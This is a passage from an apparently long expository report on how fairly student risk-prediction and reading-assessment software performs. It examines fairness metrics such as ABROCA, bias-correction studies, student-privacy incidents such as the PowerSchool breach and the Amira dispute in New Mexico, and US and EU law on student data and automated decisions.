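Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed drawing one curve for each of two groups and measuring the area between them, the Absolute Between-ROC Area:

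ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(*t*) − ROC₂(*t*)| d*t*.

Here *t* is a false-alarm rate, and ROC₁(*t*) and ROC₂(*t*) are the shares of failing students the software flags in each group when that group's false-alarm rate is *t*. If the curves coincide, ABROCA is 0. The absolute value matters when the curves cross, because a model may work better for one group at strict cut-offs and for the other at lenient ones. Subtracting one AUC from the other would make these differences cancel out.

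Gardner and colleagues wanted a fairness measure that did not depend on one preset cut-off, because the same predictions may trigger several kinds of help. Their measure, ABROCA, therefore suits a vendor whose clients choose their own cut-offs. They used it to compare how five dropout-prediction models performed for men and women, with data from 44 online courses and more than four million learners. ABROCA varied with the algorithm and the features, and the fairer models were not consistently less accurate, so a developer may be able to reduce a gap between groups by choosing a different model.

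ABROCA averages the gap between groups over all cut-offs, but a school uses only one. Suppose that at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the software catches 70% of failing students in one group and 50% in the other. If that gap shrinks steadily to zero at false-alarm rates of 0% and 20%, and the groups' ROC curves coincide above 20%, ABROCA is only 0.02. A school operating at the 10% rate would still miss 30% of failing students in one group and 50% in the other.

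Even an ABROCA of 0 does not guarantee equal errors. It compares the groups at equal false-alarm rates, but a shared cut-off can produce a different rate in each group. Suppose both groups have the same ROC curve, on which the model catches 55% of failing students at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 75% at a rate of 15%. If the school's cut-off produces a false-alarm rate of 5% in one group and 15% in the other, the model misses 45% of failing students in the first group and 25% in the second. ABROCA also does not show which group is worse off, or whether the scores are calibrated.

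Chance also inflates ABROCA, because random differences between two curves can only add to the area between them. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that worked equally well for two groups of equal size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. A value of 0.08 from 100 test students is therefore typical of a fair model and is not in itself evidence of bias.

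### How unreliable the estimates become in small groups

The same problem affects simpler measures. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, simulated predictions with the same error rate in two groups, so any gap between the groups came from chance. They varied the size of the smaller group, the share of students with each outcome and the error rate, and ran each combination 100 times.

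In one setting, a data set of 1,000 students included a group of 10, and the software misclassified 10% of students. The middle 90% of the estimated gaps in missed students ranged from about 12 percentage points in the small group's favour to 19 points against it. Larger groups gave much narrower ranges. The AUC was even less stable when only one of the 10 students had the outcome of interest. The estimated gap ranged from −0.56 to 0.40 with a weak model (a true AUC of 0.6 in both groups) and from −0.34 to 0.12 with a strong one (0.9). An AUC cannot exceed 1, so with a strong model the largest gaps produced by chance tend to run against the small group.

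Some studies have used very small groups. Choi and colleagues mention one that reported that a model was "somewhat" better for Hispanic students because its AUC was 0.81 for them and 0.80 for white students, although the study had only 18 Hispanic students. Another included 831 white students and four Native American students.

Choi and colleagues used real records of 3,630 university students, 2,381 women and 1,249 men, to predict who would graduate and who would drop out. They trained a simple model on 70% of the students and tested it on the rest. It missed 68% of the women who dropped out and 62% of the men, a gap of 6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 15. The AUC was 0.03 higher for women, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. Both intervals include zero as well as gaps large enough to matter.

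They calculated the second interval by bootstrapping, drawing 10,000 random samples of students from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the gap for each sample. Each sample contained 3,630 students, the size of the whole data set, though the test set held only about 1,090. The interval is therefore probably too narrow, and one based on the test students alone would be nearly twice as wide.

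They advise reporting confidence intervals, using at least two measures, and estimating the size of a gap instead of declaring a model "biased" or "unbiased". They recommend bootstrapping for the AUC and Newcombe's method for gaps in error rates. Newcombe's method also gives the intervals in the adviser example above. They prefer intervals to p-values because readers often take a non-significant result from a small group as proof of fairness. According to *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, researchers who declared models fair in earlier studies typically did not consider whether they had enough students to detect a gap.

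Choi and colleagues also suggest bootstrapping when a college cannot collect more data, but it works poorly for very small groups. If a group has three failing students and the software caught all of them, it will miss nobody in any random draw, and the bootstrap interval for the miss rate will run from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives 0% to 56%, which reflects the uncertainty of a three-student sample much better.

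To decide whether to keep using the software without reaching a false verdict, a college can set the largest gap it will tolerate before it sees the results. It keeps the software if the whole uncertainty interval is below that limit and changes the system if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive, and the college could pool data from several years of students to narrow the interval.

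### Six corrections that leave the model alone

A college that buys predictions from a vendor can measure unequal errors but often cannot find their cause, because it usually can't see the training data or test how a score would change if a student had a different postal code. McConvey and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a contractual right to audit often achieves little, because the systems are complex and vendors cooperate little. The vendor may also replace the model after the audit.

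Such a college can adjust the scores it receives. McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of doing so, using 168,550 records of students entering their first semester at the Ontario college. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica of the same general type and treated it as a black box. It used 46 features known at enrolment, such as school grades, English scores, age and part of the postal code. They tested the corrections on 42,138 students whose records they had not used to build the model or set up the corrections.

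In the study, "positive" means predicted success, so its "false negatives" appear in the table as false alarms and its "false positives" as missed students. Each cell gives the figure for domestic students first, then the figure for international students.

| Correction | Flagged | False alarms, as a share of successful students | Missed, as a share of unsuccessful students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% / 8% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 56% |
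| One retuned cut-off (GetFair) | 21% / 8% | 5% / 2% | 50% / 56% |
| Separate recalibration for each group (decoupled classifiers) | 24% / 8% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 56% |
| Relabelling borderline students (reject option) | 29% / 8% | 12% / 2% | 38% / 58% |
| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score" (MBS) | 24% / 9% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 55% |
| Substituting a second model's predictions (bias mitigation) | 24% / 4% | 8% / 1% | 44% / 77% |
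| A separate cut-off for each group (GBCP) | 53% / 56% | 37% / 50% | 16% / 9% |

Before any correction, the software flagged domestic students three times as often as international ones. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in outcomes, since the study's figures imply that about 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students were unsuccessful. McConvey and colleagues call international students the advantaged group because the software predicted success for more of them. But a prediction of success doesn't help a student who needs an adviser's call, and the software missed a larger share of struggling international students than of struggling domestic ones.

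Two corrections widened the gap in flag rates that they were meant to close. The researchers had programmed both to treat the smaller group as disadvantaged, which was the international students, who already had the lower flag rate. Among students with a 40–60% predicted chance of success, the reject option cleared the international students and flagged the domestic ones, and the gap in flag rates grew from 16 to 21 percentage points. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The share of struggling international students who were missed, and so would get no call from an adviser, rose from 56% to 77%.

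The researchers reran both methods after setting them to favour the group with the higher flag rate. Bias mitigation now changed nothing, because other parts of the procedure were also designed for a small disadvantaged group. The reject option worked much better. The gap in flag rates fell to about 9 points, and the software missed 50% of struggling domestic students and 46% of struggling international ones. However, the study's figures imply that the software missed about 230 more students in total, while raising about 75 fewer false alarms. A college might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it would need to be aware of it.

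GBCP came closest to equal flag rates, but it flagged about half of all students. The uncorrected software flagged 8–25% of students, depending on the group, which McConvey and colleagues consider typical of what advisers can handle. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, flagging half would give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

However, the researchers chose the method's 50% target. A college could instead flag 18% of each group, or about as many students as before. The groups' unequal outcomes would then be the difficulty. If 34% of domestic students will be unsuccessful and the software can flag only 18% of domestic students, it will miss nearly half of those who struggle, even if it ranks every student perfectly. GBCP's results also show what more advisers could achieve, since flagging half of the students reduced the share missed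 to 16% and 9%.

Applying MBS to gender produced the clearest example of what the researchers call "fairness theatre", in which a dashboard improves while students' situations do not. MBS equalised false-alarm rates for men and women at almost zero by flagging far fewer students of either sex. This would have looked like a success to a college that monitored only false alarms, but the share of struggling students missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

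The remaining corrections did very little. Recalibrating each group separately changed no predictions when the researchers corrected for gender or residency. Retuning the single cut-off changed some predictions, but the cut-off returned to roughly its original value at the settings that gave fairness the most weight. The researchers did not test a seventh method, which could compare only two groups at a time and, by their estimate, would have taken months of computing for a single comparison of domestic and international students.

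No correction reliably helped the smallest group, students whose gender the college either did not know or recorded as neither male nor female. The test set contained 42 of these students, of whom 18 succeeded. The uncorrected software wrongly flagged 6 of the 18 (33%, with a confidence interval from 12% to 57%), compared with 3% of successful women and 7% of successful men. Although the interval is very wide, all of it lies above the other groups' rates. After the MBS correction, none of the 18 were wrongly flagged. The bootstrap interval for that result was 0% to 0%, but the Wilson formula gives 0% to 18%.

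It is unclear how far these results apply elsewhere. The replica may make different errors from the vendor's model, the data did not include race, disability or income, and the rule about the smaller group came from the researchers' own versions of the two methods. Despite these limits, a college that buys a "fairness correction" should ask which group it will favour and how many students in each group it will newly flag or stop flagging.

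### Changing the data or the model

Developers have more options, because they can alter the training data or the model. For example, they can give some students more weight in training, add artificial student records, or adjust features so they reveal less about a student's group. In some studies the results are better than those from Ontario, but the drawbacks vary widely.

In 2022, Stinar and Bosch's *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* tested four corrections on three models that predicted whether Texas students would pass state tests. Measures of fairness improved by 22% on average. But the uncorrected models had AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.62, and after correction these fell to between 0.38 and 0.53, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Fairness measures can improve this way because guessing treats groups alike, and Gardner and colleagues had already noted that a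 developer could reduce ABROCA to zero by making some predictions random. Despite the average improvement, three of the four corrections widened the gap in predicted pass rates for one of the models.

Four years later, Lin and Stinar, in *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, compared four ways of changing the data before training. They used four small data sets, of 145 to 714 students, and looked only at gaps between men and women. The largest gap was in a set of 395 maths students.

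| Correction | Gap in predicted pass rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 points | 0.58 |
| Reweighting students | 4 points | 0.61 |
| Adding artificial students to balance outcomes (SMOTE) | 32 points | 0.63 |
| Adding them to balance outcomes and sexes (Fair-SMOTE) | 24 points | 0.64 |
| Adjusting the features (disparate impact remover) | 2 points | 0.44 |

Reweighting nearly closed the gap without making the model less accurate. Adjusting the features closed it slightly further, but the resulting model ranked students worse than chance. SMOTE increased bias by this measure, although Lin and Stinar write that all four methods reduced it in this data set.

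No single method was best across the other data sets. Reweighting also worked well for students of Portuguese, where it cut the gap from 9 points to 1 with no change in AUC. In the smallest set, of 145 students, reweighting turned a 3-point gap into a 4-point gap in the other direction and reduced the AUC from 0.77 to 0.60. That set had 58 women, so the change in the gap could easily be due to chance. In a physics course, adjusting the features raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.89. This is hard to explain, because removing information about gender should not make marks so much easier to predict, and the result needs repeating.

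Balancing the data can also widen the gaps between groups. In *Balancing Act*, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) tried to predict which of 215 Advanced Placement statistics students at seven Indiana high schools would score below 3 out of 5, the mark colleges usually require for credit, in the final exam. On the original data, their models missed about 60–70% of the students at risk. The researchers then balanced the data by repeating the records of the roughly 25 students who were neither white nor Asian. Accuracy rose sharply, but the gap between racial groups in the share of students flagged as at risk widened at all three points in the course that they examined.

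Next they adjusted the cut-offs for each group, which again narrowed the gap in flag rates. This slightly reduced accuracy early in the course and tended to widen the gap in precision. Removing race from the features barely changed accuracy, as in the larger studies of dropout. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a school could make fair and accurate predictions after the first review assignment, because by then the average gaps were all below 20 percentage points.

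That limit is generous, since a system that missed 30% of struggling students in one group and 49% in another would pass. The gaps are also based on very few students. The test set was a quarter of the students, which on the original data means about six who were neither white nor Asian, so one student could change that group's flag rate by 17 points. The researchers' significance tests compared four models on the same students and do not account for this. The researchers also appear to have duplicated the records before separating out the test set. If so, the models were trained on many of the students they were tested on, which could explain much of the rise in accuracy.

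*Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Opoku, Pei and Xing, 2025) reports more encouraging results than the Indiana study, from a much larger sample of 25,690 Open University records. It examined gaps by sex, age, disability and local deprivation. Three of the corrections it tested changed the data by reweighting it, removing the sensitive characteristic or adjusting the other features. With these, balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of passing and failing students placed correctly, mostly stayed near 0.78, and the gaps between groups were small. The fourth correction adjusted the model's outputs afterwards, as a college with purchased software would have to do. It reduced accuracy and left larger gaps for age, disability and deprivation.

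These models had an easier task than an early warning system because their features included a student's average mark and total clicks, apparently over the whole course, which is a form of leakage. A fairness correction that does not reduce accuracy with such strong predictors may reduce it in the first week, when there is little data on each student.

Reweighting has the best record in these studies and is a sensible correction to try first. It failed in some of them, however, so developers should count missed students and false alarms in every group before and after reweighting, using students left out of the training data. All the studies used past records, so none shows that a corrected model led advisers to help different students or that more of those students passed.

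## Privacy of student records and inferred tiers

To compare the algorithm's errors across groups, an auditor needs sensitive facts about students, such as their race, disability and family income. Someone could steal or misuse any of these facts that a school holds. The tier is sensitive too, even if the school already held all the data used to infer it.

### A tier is new information about a child

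Suppose a school and a ten-year-old boy's mother both know that he has missed 14 days, moved house twice and gets free lunches. Software compares him with past students and estimates a 40% chance that he will leave school without graduating. His mother never supplied that figure and may not know it exists. She gave the school her address so it could reach her and applied for the lunches so her son could eat. Students in Wisconsin could likewise go through most of school without knowing they had a risk score.

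A tier can also reveal the facts it is based on. Suppose 30% of a school's students are poor, and the software flags 40% of the poor students and 10% of the others. Anyone who sees that a student is flagged can infer a 63% chance that she is poor, even if the school keeps its income data private.

Software can show a child's tier to every member of staff with a login, including people who have never met the child. Teachers also form opinions about children, and no privacy rule could stop them, but those opinions mostly stay with the teacher. Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that a prediction can't help a child unless someone makes it. That is a reason to make the prediction, but not to keep it from the child's parents, who may be able to do more about it than the school can.

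### Too much data, leaks, reuse and old labels

A school collects too much when it gathers data it does not need for its purpose. New Mexico requires the reading program Amira only from kindergarten to second grade, but Albuquerque's school district also used it to make weekly voice recordings of third graders and four-year-olds, according to Jones, a reporter for the local outlet The Paper. The extra recordings may have helped some children learn to read, but they were not needed for the state's test.

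The largest recent leak of school records happened at PowerSchool, an American company whose software stores them for thousands of districts. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to enter its customer support portal and copy records. They included names, addresses and birth dates, and for some students medical notes or Social Security numbers. PowerSchool found the theft on 28 December and told schools in January. US prosecutors say it affected more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers.

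PowerSchool paid a ransom and received a video that supposedly showed the thief deleting the data, but in May 2025 extortionists used the same data to threaten individual school districts. Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old college student in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million. Texas sued the company in September 2025. In November, privacy commissioners in Ontario and Alberta criticised school boards for weak contracts and for not limiting the company's remote access to their records. PowerSchool also sells risk predictions, so a thief who reached that part of a school's data could learn which children the company had rated likely to fail.

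In Pasco County, Florida, the school district itself gave the sheriff's office access to its records, so better passwords would not have protected them. The Tampa Bay Times reported in November 2020 that the office had combined data from the district's early warning system, such as grades and attendance, with child-welfare and police records to list 420 children it thought might "fall into a life of crime". A poor grade or a history of being abused could count against a child. Parents did not know about the list, and the district's superintendent said he had not known about it either.

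The sheriff's office said its deputies in schools used the list to offer mentoring and other support. Even if they did, the district had collected the data to help students graduate, and a D in maths is poor evidence that a child will commit a crime. The US Department of Education opened an investigation in April 2021, and the next month the district and the sheriff agreed to end the deputies' access to the early warning data. In December 2024 the office paid $105,000 to settle a lawsuit over a related programme, in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people it had listed as likely offenders. The office admitted violating their constitutional rights.

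Labels can also do harm when they are out of date, since many students change tier within a year, as they did in Nevada. A girl rated "weak" in second grade may catch up in third but still have the old tier in her file when she starts middle school. Her new teachers will not have met her, and in the early experiments false labels affected teachers most when they did not yet know the student. Keeping old records also makes a leak worse. After the PowerSchool theft, Toronto's school board warned that the stolen data could include students enrolled as far back as 1985.

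### The dispute over Amira in New Mexico

In *School Year 2025–2026 Assessment & Accountability Program Requirements* (2025), Mariana Padilla, who heads New Mexico's Public Education Department, required schools to give every child from kindergarten to second grade the Amira test three times a year. Children in performance levels 1, 2 and 3, who were not yet proficient, had to take it every month. The department did not let parents opt out of required tests.

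A low tier therefore meant more recordings of a child's voice. This probably affected most children, since by the company's own figures fewer than half of pupils in each of these grades were proficient. The department's spokesperson, Janelle Taylor García, later said that Amira does not make "instructional decisions". This is strictly true, but the state used the levels Amira assigned to decide which children to test monthly.

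In *AI in K-12 Education*, a briefing for state legislators, Ortiz (2026) reported that the company stored the audio without names for as long as the state's contract lasted, though districts could ask it to delete recordings. Ortiz could not tell how the department had vetted the program. New Mexico had no statewide standards for buying AI tools, no formal process for evaluating them and no student-privacy requirements specific to AI.

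Teachers complained to the Albuquerque Journal that Amira's scores did not always match what children could do, especially children with a foreign accent or a speech disorder, according to Government Technology's *New Mexico Education Committee Recommends AI Oversight Body*. These are individual reports, so they cannot show how often the errors happen.

The company replied with Amira Learning's *Delivering Equity* (2026). Its main point is that Amira has the text on the page, so it only has to check whether a child read each word correctly, not transcribe whatever she says. The people who label its training recordings are told to ignore substitutions that come from an accent, such as a Spanish speaker's "h" sound for "j". The company concedes that Amira does not fully discount an accent when it sounds the same as a reading error, and the teachers' complaints are most plausible in those cases.

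In a 2026 study at seven Texas schools, Amira and human scorers agreed on 96.9% of about 302,000 words. Agreement was 97.2% for native English speakers and 95.8% for children with another first language. The software and the scorers therefore disagreed 1.5 times as often about the second group (4.2% of words against 2.8%), though the company behind Amira treats the gap as too small to matter. The company's chief AI scientist reviewed the results.

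High agreement on single words is also easy to achieve because children read most words correctly. If a child reads 95 words in 100 correctly, software that marked every word correct would agree with a human scorer 95% of the time. Amira Learning reports two better measures. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.70 in Texas. In a separate test set, the number of words read correctly per minute correlated at 0.99 or more with human scores for every group. This is strong evidence that Amira ranks readers, including English learners, much as people do. But these results are grouped by race and first language, so they do not settle the complaint about speech disorders.

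The company also argues that a biased test would have flagged more of New Mexico's English learners as struggling readers than the old keyboard-based test did. The share flagged instead fell from 54% to 40% after the new test replaced the old one, and from 29% to 24% among other pupils. The table shows the share who reached proficiency by the middle of the year.

| | English learners, old test | Others, old test | English learners, Amira | Others, Amira |
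|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 10.4% | 31.4% | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Grade 1 | 13.0% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 35.6% |
| Grade 2 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 27.7% | 41.5% |

Amira Learning says that the gap narrowed in every grade, which is true when it is measured as the ratio of the English learners' rate to the other pupils' rate. In percentage points, the kindergarten gap grew from 21.0 to 23.6, and kindergarten is one of the two grades where the company says spoken tasks count most. The comparison also can't distinguish a fairer test from an easier one.

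Casap makes the best case for the program from the child's point of view in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*. He cites state figures showing that the previous screener flagged 45% of first graders for signs of dyslexia, often because English was not their first language. Amira flagged 16.7%, which is close to national estimates. If he is right, the previous screener wrongly labelled thousands of children, and districts that drop Amira could bring back some of those false alarms. But a plausible rate does not show that Amira flagged the right children. Checking that would require full examinations of both flagged and unflagged children.

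The recordings turned the complaints into a revolt. Parents feared that the company was using their children's voices to train commercial products. One Albuquerque mother told Robbins that she wanted her child assessed, but that the program had collected her child's data for a year without her knowledge. In the Idaho Department of Education's *Amira Data Privacy*, the company's chief AI scientist says that student data never trains public AI models or those of outside companies. This assurance does not cover the company's own models, which it says it trained on more than 100,000 hours of children's speech from real tests.

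Santa Fe paused the program on 30 July 2026. Los Alamos followed within days and switched to a test given by a teacher. Its superintendent wrote that the district switched because she could not tell families where the recordings were or who could hear them. On 4 August the state allowed districts to use a paper version or apply for a waiver to use another test.

Albuquerque's school district kept Amira, although parents and other campaigners brought its board nearly 800 signatures on 19 August. The company deleted the district's recordings from earlier years, and the district said it would delete new test recordings within 48 hours. Reports differ on whether the district also cut back on recording. Jones wrote that it had strengthened its commitment to the weekly sessions, whereas KUNM's *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes* (2026) reported that it would record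 less. Willis's *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment’s future* (2026) reported that Las Cruces also received written confirmation that its earlier recordings had been deleted.

In the last week of August, 35 state lawmakers from both parties wrote to Padilla. Romero (2026), in *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*, reports that they asked her to tell parents more and to require parental consent in future. They also warned of "model drift", in which the system's behaviour could change as it trained on children's data. Willis (2026), in *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers*, reports that the company disputed this. Drift would matter for tiers because a child's level could change between autumn and spring even if the child's reading had not.

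By 1 September, 18 of the state's 89 districts and 100 charter schools had chosen other tests. The department now let districts delete recordings daily, weekly or at the end of the year, or not save them at all. It also invited proposals for future reading and maths tests.

The state has since proposed a student-privacy rule that would allow some AI training, according to Willis (2026), in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, published on 2 November. The rule would not apply to existing contracts, so it seems the current Amira contract would be unaffected. The department also maintains that the recordings are not voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice used to recognise the speaker. Colorado's consumer privacy law makes the same distinction, including voiceprints but not audio recordings in its definition of biometric data (Biometric Update, *Colorado’s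 consumer privacy law gets expanded biometric protections in draft rules*). A recording is not itself a voiceprint, but anyone who has a clear recording can make a voiceprint from it later, so deleting the audio protects a child better than relying on this definition.

### What American law gives families

The main federal law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which applies to schools and colleges that receive federal education money. Schools must let parents inspect their child's education records within 45 days of a request. Parents may also ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement to the record. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college.

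An education record is one that relates directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. A tier stored under a child's name appears to qualify. A label such as "weak" probably counts if it appears on a shared dashboard, but not if it is in a teacher's private notes that nobody else reads. A score that software calculates each time someone opens a page, and never saves, is harder to classify.

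FERPA's right to correction is much less useful for challenging a tier than for fixing a factual error. If a clerk enters another student's absences in Maya's record, her parents can have them removed, and the software will then recalculate her tier. But if her parents accept every fact and object that the algorithm gives too much weight to her postcode, FERPA probably won't help them. The Department of Education does not let families use the correction process to challenge a grade, an opinion or a substantive decision about a student, and a school could say that a tier is one of these. Parents also can't ask to see a tier unless they know it exists, and FERPA doesn't require the school to tell them.

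Schools normally need consent to share identifiable records, but an exception lets them treat a vendor as a "school official". The vendor must do work that staff would otherwise do and use the records only for the purpose the school shared them for, and the school must keep direct control over how the vendor handles them. This exception lets Amira and PowerSchool hold children's records without asking each parent.

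According to Jones, Albuquerque city councillor Stephanie Telles warned that FERPA could let companies train commercial models on children's voices without consent. The exception does not let a vendor do this with identifiable records. However, FERPA does not protect records once a school or vendor has properly removed everything that could identify the student, and it is debatable whether removing the name from a child's voice recording is enough. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families cannot sue under FERPA, but they can complain to the Department of Education.

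The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives extra protection to children under 13, and it binds companies rather than schools. The Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now bans keeping children's data indefinitely and requires separate parental consent before a company gives the data to others to train AI. It also now counts voiceprints as personal information. This last change matters less for Amira, because the rule already covered any audio file containing a child's voice.

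Schools often give COPPA consent on parents' behalf, provided the company uses the data only for education. The commission considered writing this arrangement into the amended rule but left it out, so the arrangement still rests on guidance. COPPA also applies to tiers only in limited cases. Because the Act covers information that a company collects *from* a child, the commission did not add inferred data to its definition of personal information. It noted that the rule could still cover an inference combined with other personal information. The rule might therefore cover a tier stored with a seven-year-old's name and recordings, but it would not cover one that a school calculates from its own attendance register.

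State laws may cover tiers more directly. California's 2014 student-privacy law, which many states have copied, protects information that an education company gathers about a student, such as grades, evaluations and voice recordings. A tier produced by the company seems to count as an evaluation. The company can't sell such information, use it for targeted advertising, or build a profile of a student except for school purposes. But sorting students for their school is a school purpose, so the law restricts what the company does with a tier without preventing it from producing one. The EU's GDPR and AI Act address such profiling more directly.

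### Collecting less data while still checking for bias

Privacy advocates ask schools to collect less data and delete it sooner, which can make errors harder to find. The Texas study was possible because people could listen to 1,827 recordings and rescore them. If a district deletes the audio within 48 hours, as Albuquerque does, a teacher who doubts a child's level has at most two days to check it. If the district saves no audio, the teacher can only retest the child.

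The same students often have the most at stake in both privacy and fairness. Amira Learning says it trained its model on a disproportionate number of recordings of Black, Latino and English-learner children so that it would not mishear them. Those children got a fairer test because the company held more recordings of them. At the Ontario college, by contrast, missing data prevented an audit of the errors for first-generation students.

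American schools already collect race, disability and English-learner status for other reasons, so the practical question is often who needs to see them. A vendor can send each student's score to the district under a code number. An analyst at the district, or at a university it trusts, then matches the scores with group membership and outcomes, publishes the error rates and deletes the matched file. The vendor never receives the students' race, and teachers never see it beside the tier. This would work for most software that districts buy, though a small district may not have anyone with the skills or time to do the matching.

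A district could quickly delete nearly all recordings and keep a small sample from families who agree. It would need to compare the volunteers with other pupils, since the parents most worried about their child's accent might also be the least willing to share a recording. The district could also remove old tiers from teachers' screens after a year and let researchers keep a coded copy. That would protect the girl who caught up in third grade and still allow a study like the one in Wisconsin, which needed years of past scores.

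Guessing students' race from their names and addresses is a poorer solution. The school does not have to ask, but each guess is another inference about a child that her family does not know about, and wrong guesses distort the audit.

Publishing results can also expose individual students. If a district reports that the software missed all three failing Indigenous students in a year group, classmates may be able to identify them. The district can protect students by adding random noise to each published count. With a common setting, the noise typically changes a count by about 3. When the software misses 60 of 200 failing students, that moves the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, but when it misses 8 of 20, it moves the rate by 14. The noise therefore reduces accuracy most in small groups, where the estimates were already weakest. A district can reduce this problem by combining several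 years of data before publishing, or by giving the exact figures to an auditor who must keep them confidential.

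## Laws and rules on sorting students by software

Privacy laws mostly control who may hold a student's data, while other laws limit the decisions a school may make with it. Suppose a company sells software that uses 14-year-olds' marks, attendance, behaviour records and postcodes to sort them into three tiers and recommend a maths group for each pupil. A teacher sees the recommendation and makes the placement.

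As of December 2026, few AI-specific rules apply to software that sorts students. The EU has postponed its main ones until December 2027, and Colorado's are due to start in January 2027. Older laws on discrimination and data protection already apply, and under data protection law much depends on whether the teacher really makes the decision.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" uses of AI. These uses, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, include deciding who gets into a school or college, evaluating what students have learned (including to steer their learning), assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Recital 56*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that such systems can shape the course of a person's education and working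 life.

The imagined product fits the list twice, because it evaluates pupils' learning in order to steer it and assesses what level of teaching they should get. Dropout-warning software is harder to classify if it only predicts who will leave and prompts an adviser to call, because it does not clearly evaluate learning or set anyone's level of education. The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025) asked the Commission to clarify undefined terms in the high-risk rules, focusing on education. The Commission has since published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

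A colour-coded attendance sheet would probably fall outside the Act, because software that only carries out rules written by people does not count as AI.

The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk because they do only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. Software that files enrolment forms by year group could qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The imagined product therefore cannot qualify, because putting a pupil in a tier is profiling, however small a part the tier plays in the final decision.

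The table gives the main duties for a high-risk system.

| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| The maker | Manage risks, check the training data for bias and gaps, test accuracy, document the system, have it keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and register it |
| The school | Follow the maker's instructions, give oversight to trained staff, watch for problems, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell pupils that the system helps to decide about them |
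| A state school, in addition | Assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using the system |

No outside body has to approve an education product before it goes on sale, since the maker itself checks that it complies.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date for AI systems used in education to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, before the original start date (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)).

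Systems already on the market when the duties start will have even longer to comply, because the Act exempts them until the maker significantly changes the design. Under the 2024 text, older systems meant for public authorities had until August 2030. A company that sells its tiering software before December 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years. It is unclear whether retraining the model every summer would count as a significant change.

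The EU has banned emotion recognition in schools and workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, confirms that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, including this ban. If the imagined product used a webcam to judge whether pupils looked bored and fed the result into their tiers, it would be illegal in the EU today.

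The Commission reads the ban as covering software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. A program that infers boredom from a pupil's wrong answers would probably be legal, even if it were no more accurate.

The amendment also makes fairness audits easier. It widens the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). European schools and vendors have often lacked a clear right to use data on ethnicity or disability for this purpose.

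### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies to the product. The school must tell families what data it uses and why, and will probably have to assess the risks in writing before it starts profiling children.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which usually include the right to ask for a human to step in and to contest the result. According to the preamble, such decisions should not concern a child, though regulators do not treat this as an absolute ban.

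A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for a school to argue that Article 22 cannot apply if a teacher approves every placement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation of her score, since the lender could not give one and the agency would not have had to.

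The ruling concerned credit, and no rule specifies how heavily a teacher must rely on a tier before the same reasoning applies. Suppose a teacher follows the software's recommendation for 97 of 100 pupils. That alone proves little, because she and the software both use the pupils' marks and would often agree anyway. But if she wrote down her own placements first, and 80 matched the software's, then reaching 97 matches after seeing the recommendations would mean she had switched to the software's placement in 17 of the 20 disagreements. That would be strong evidence that the software is deciding the placements on which they initially disagree.

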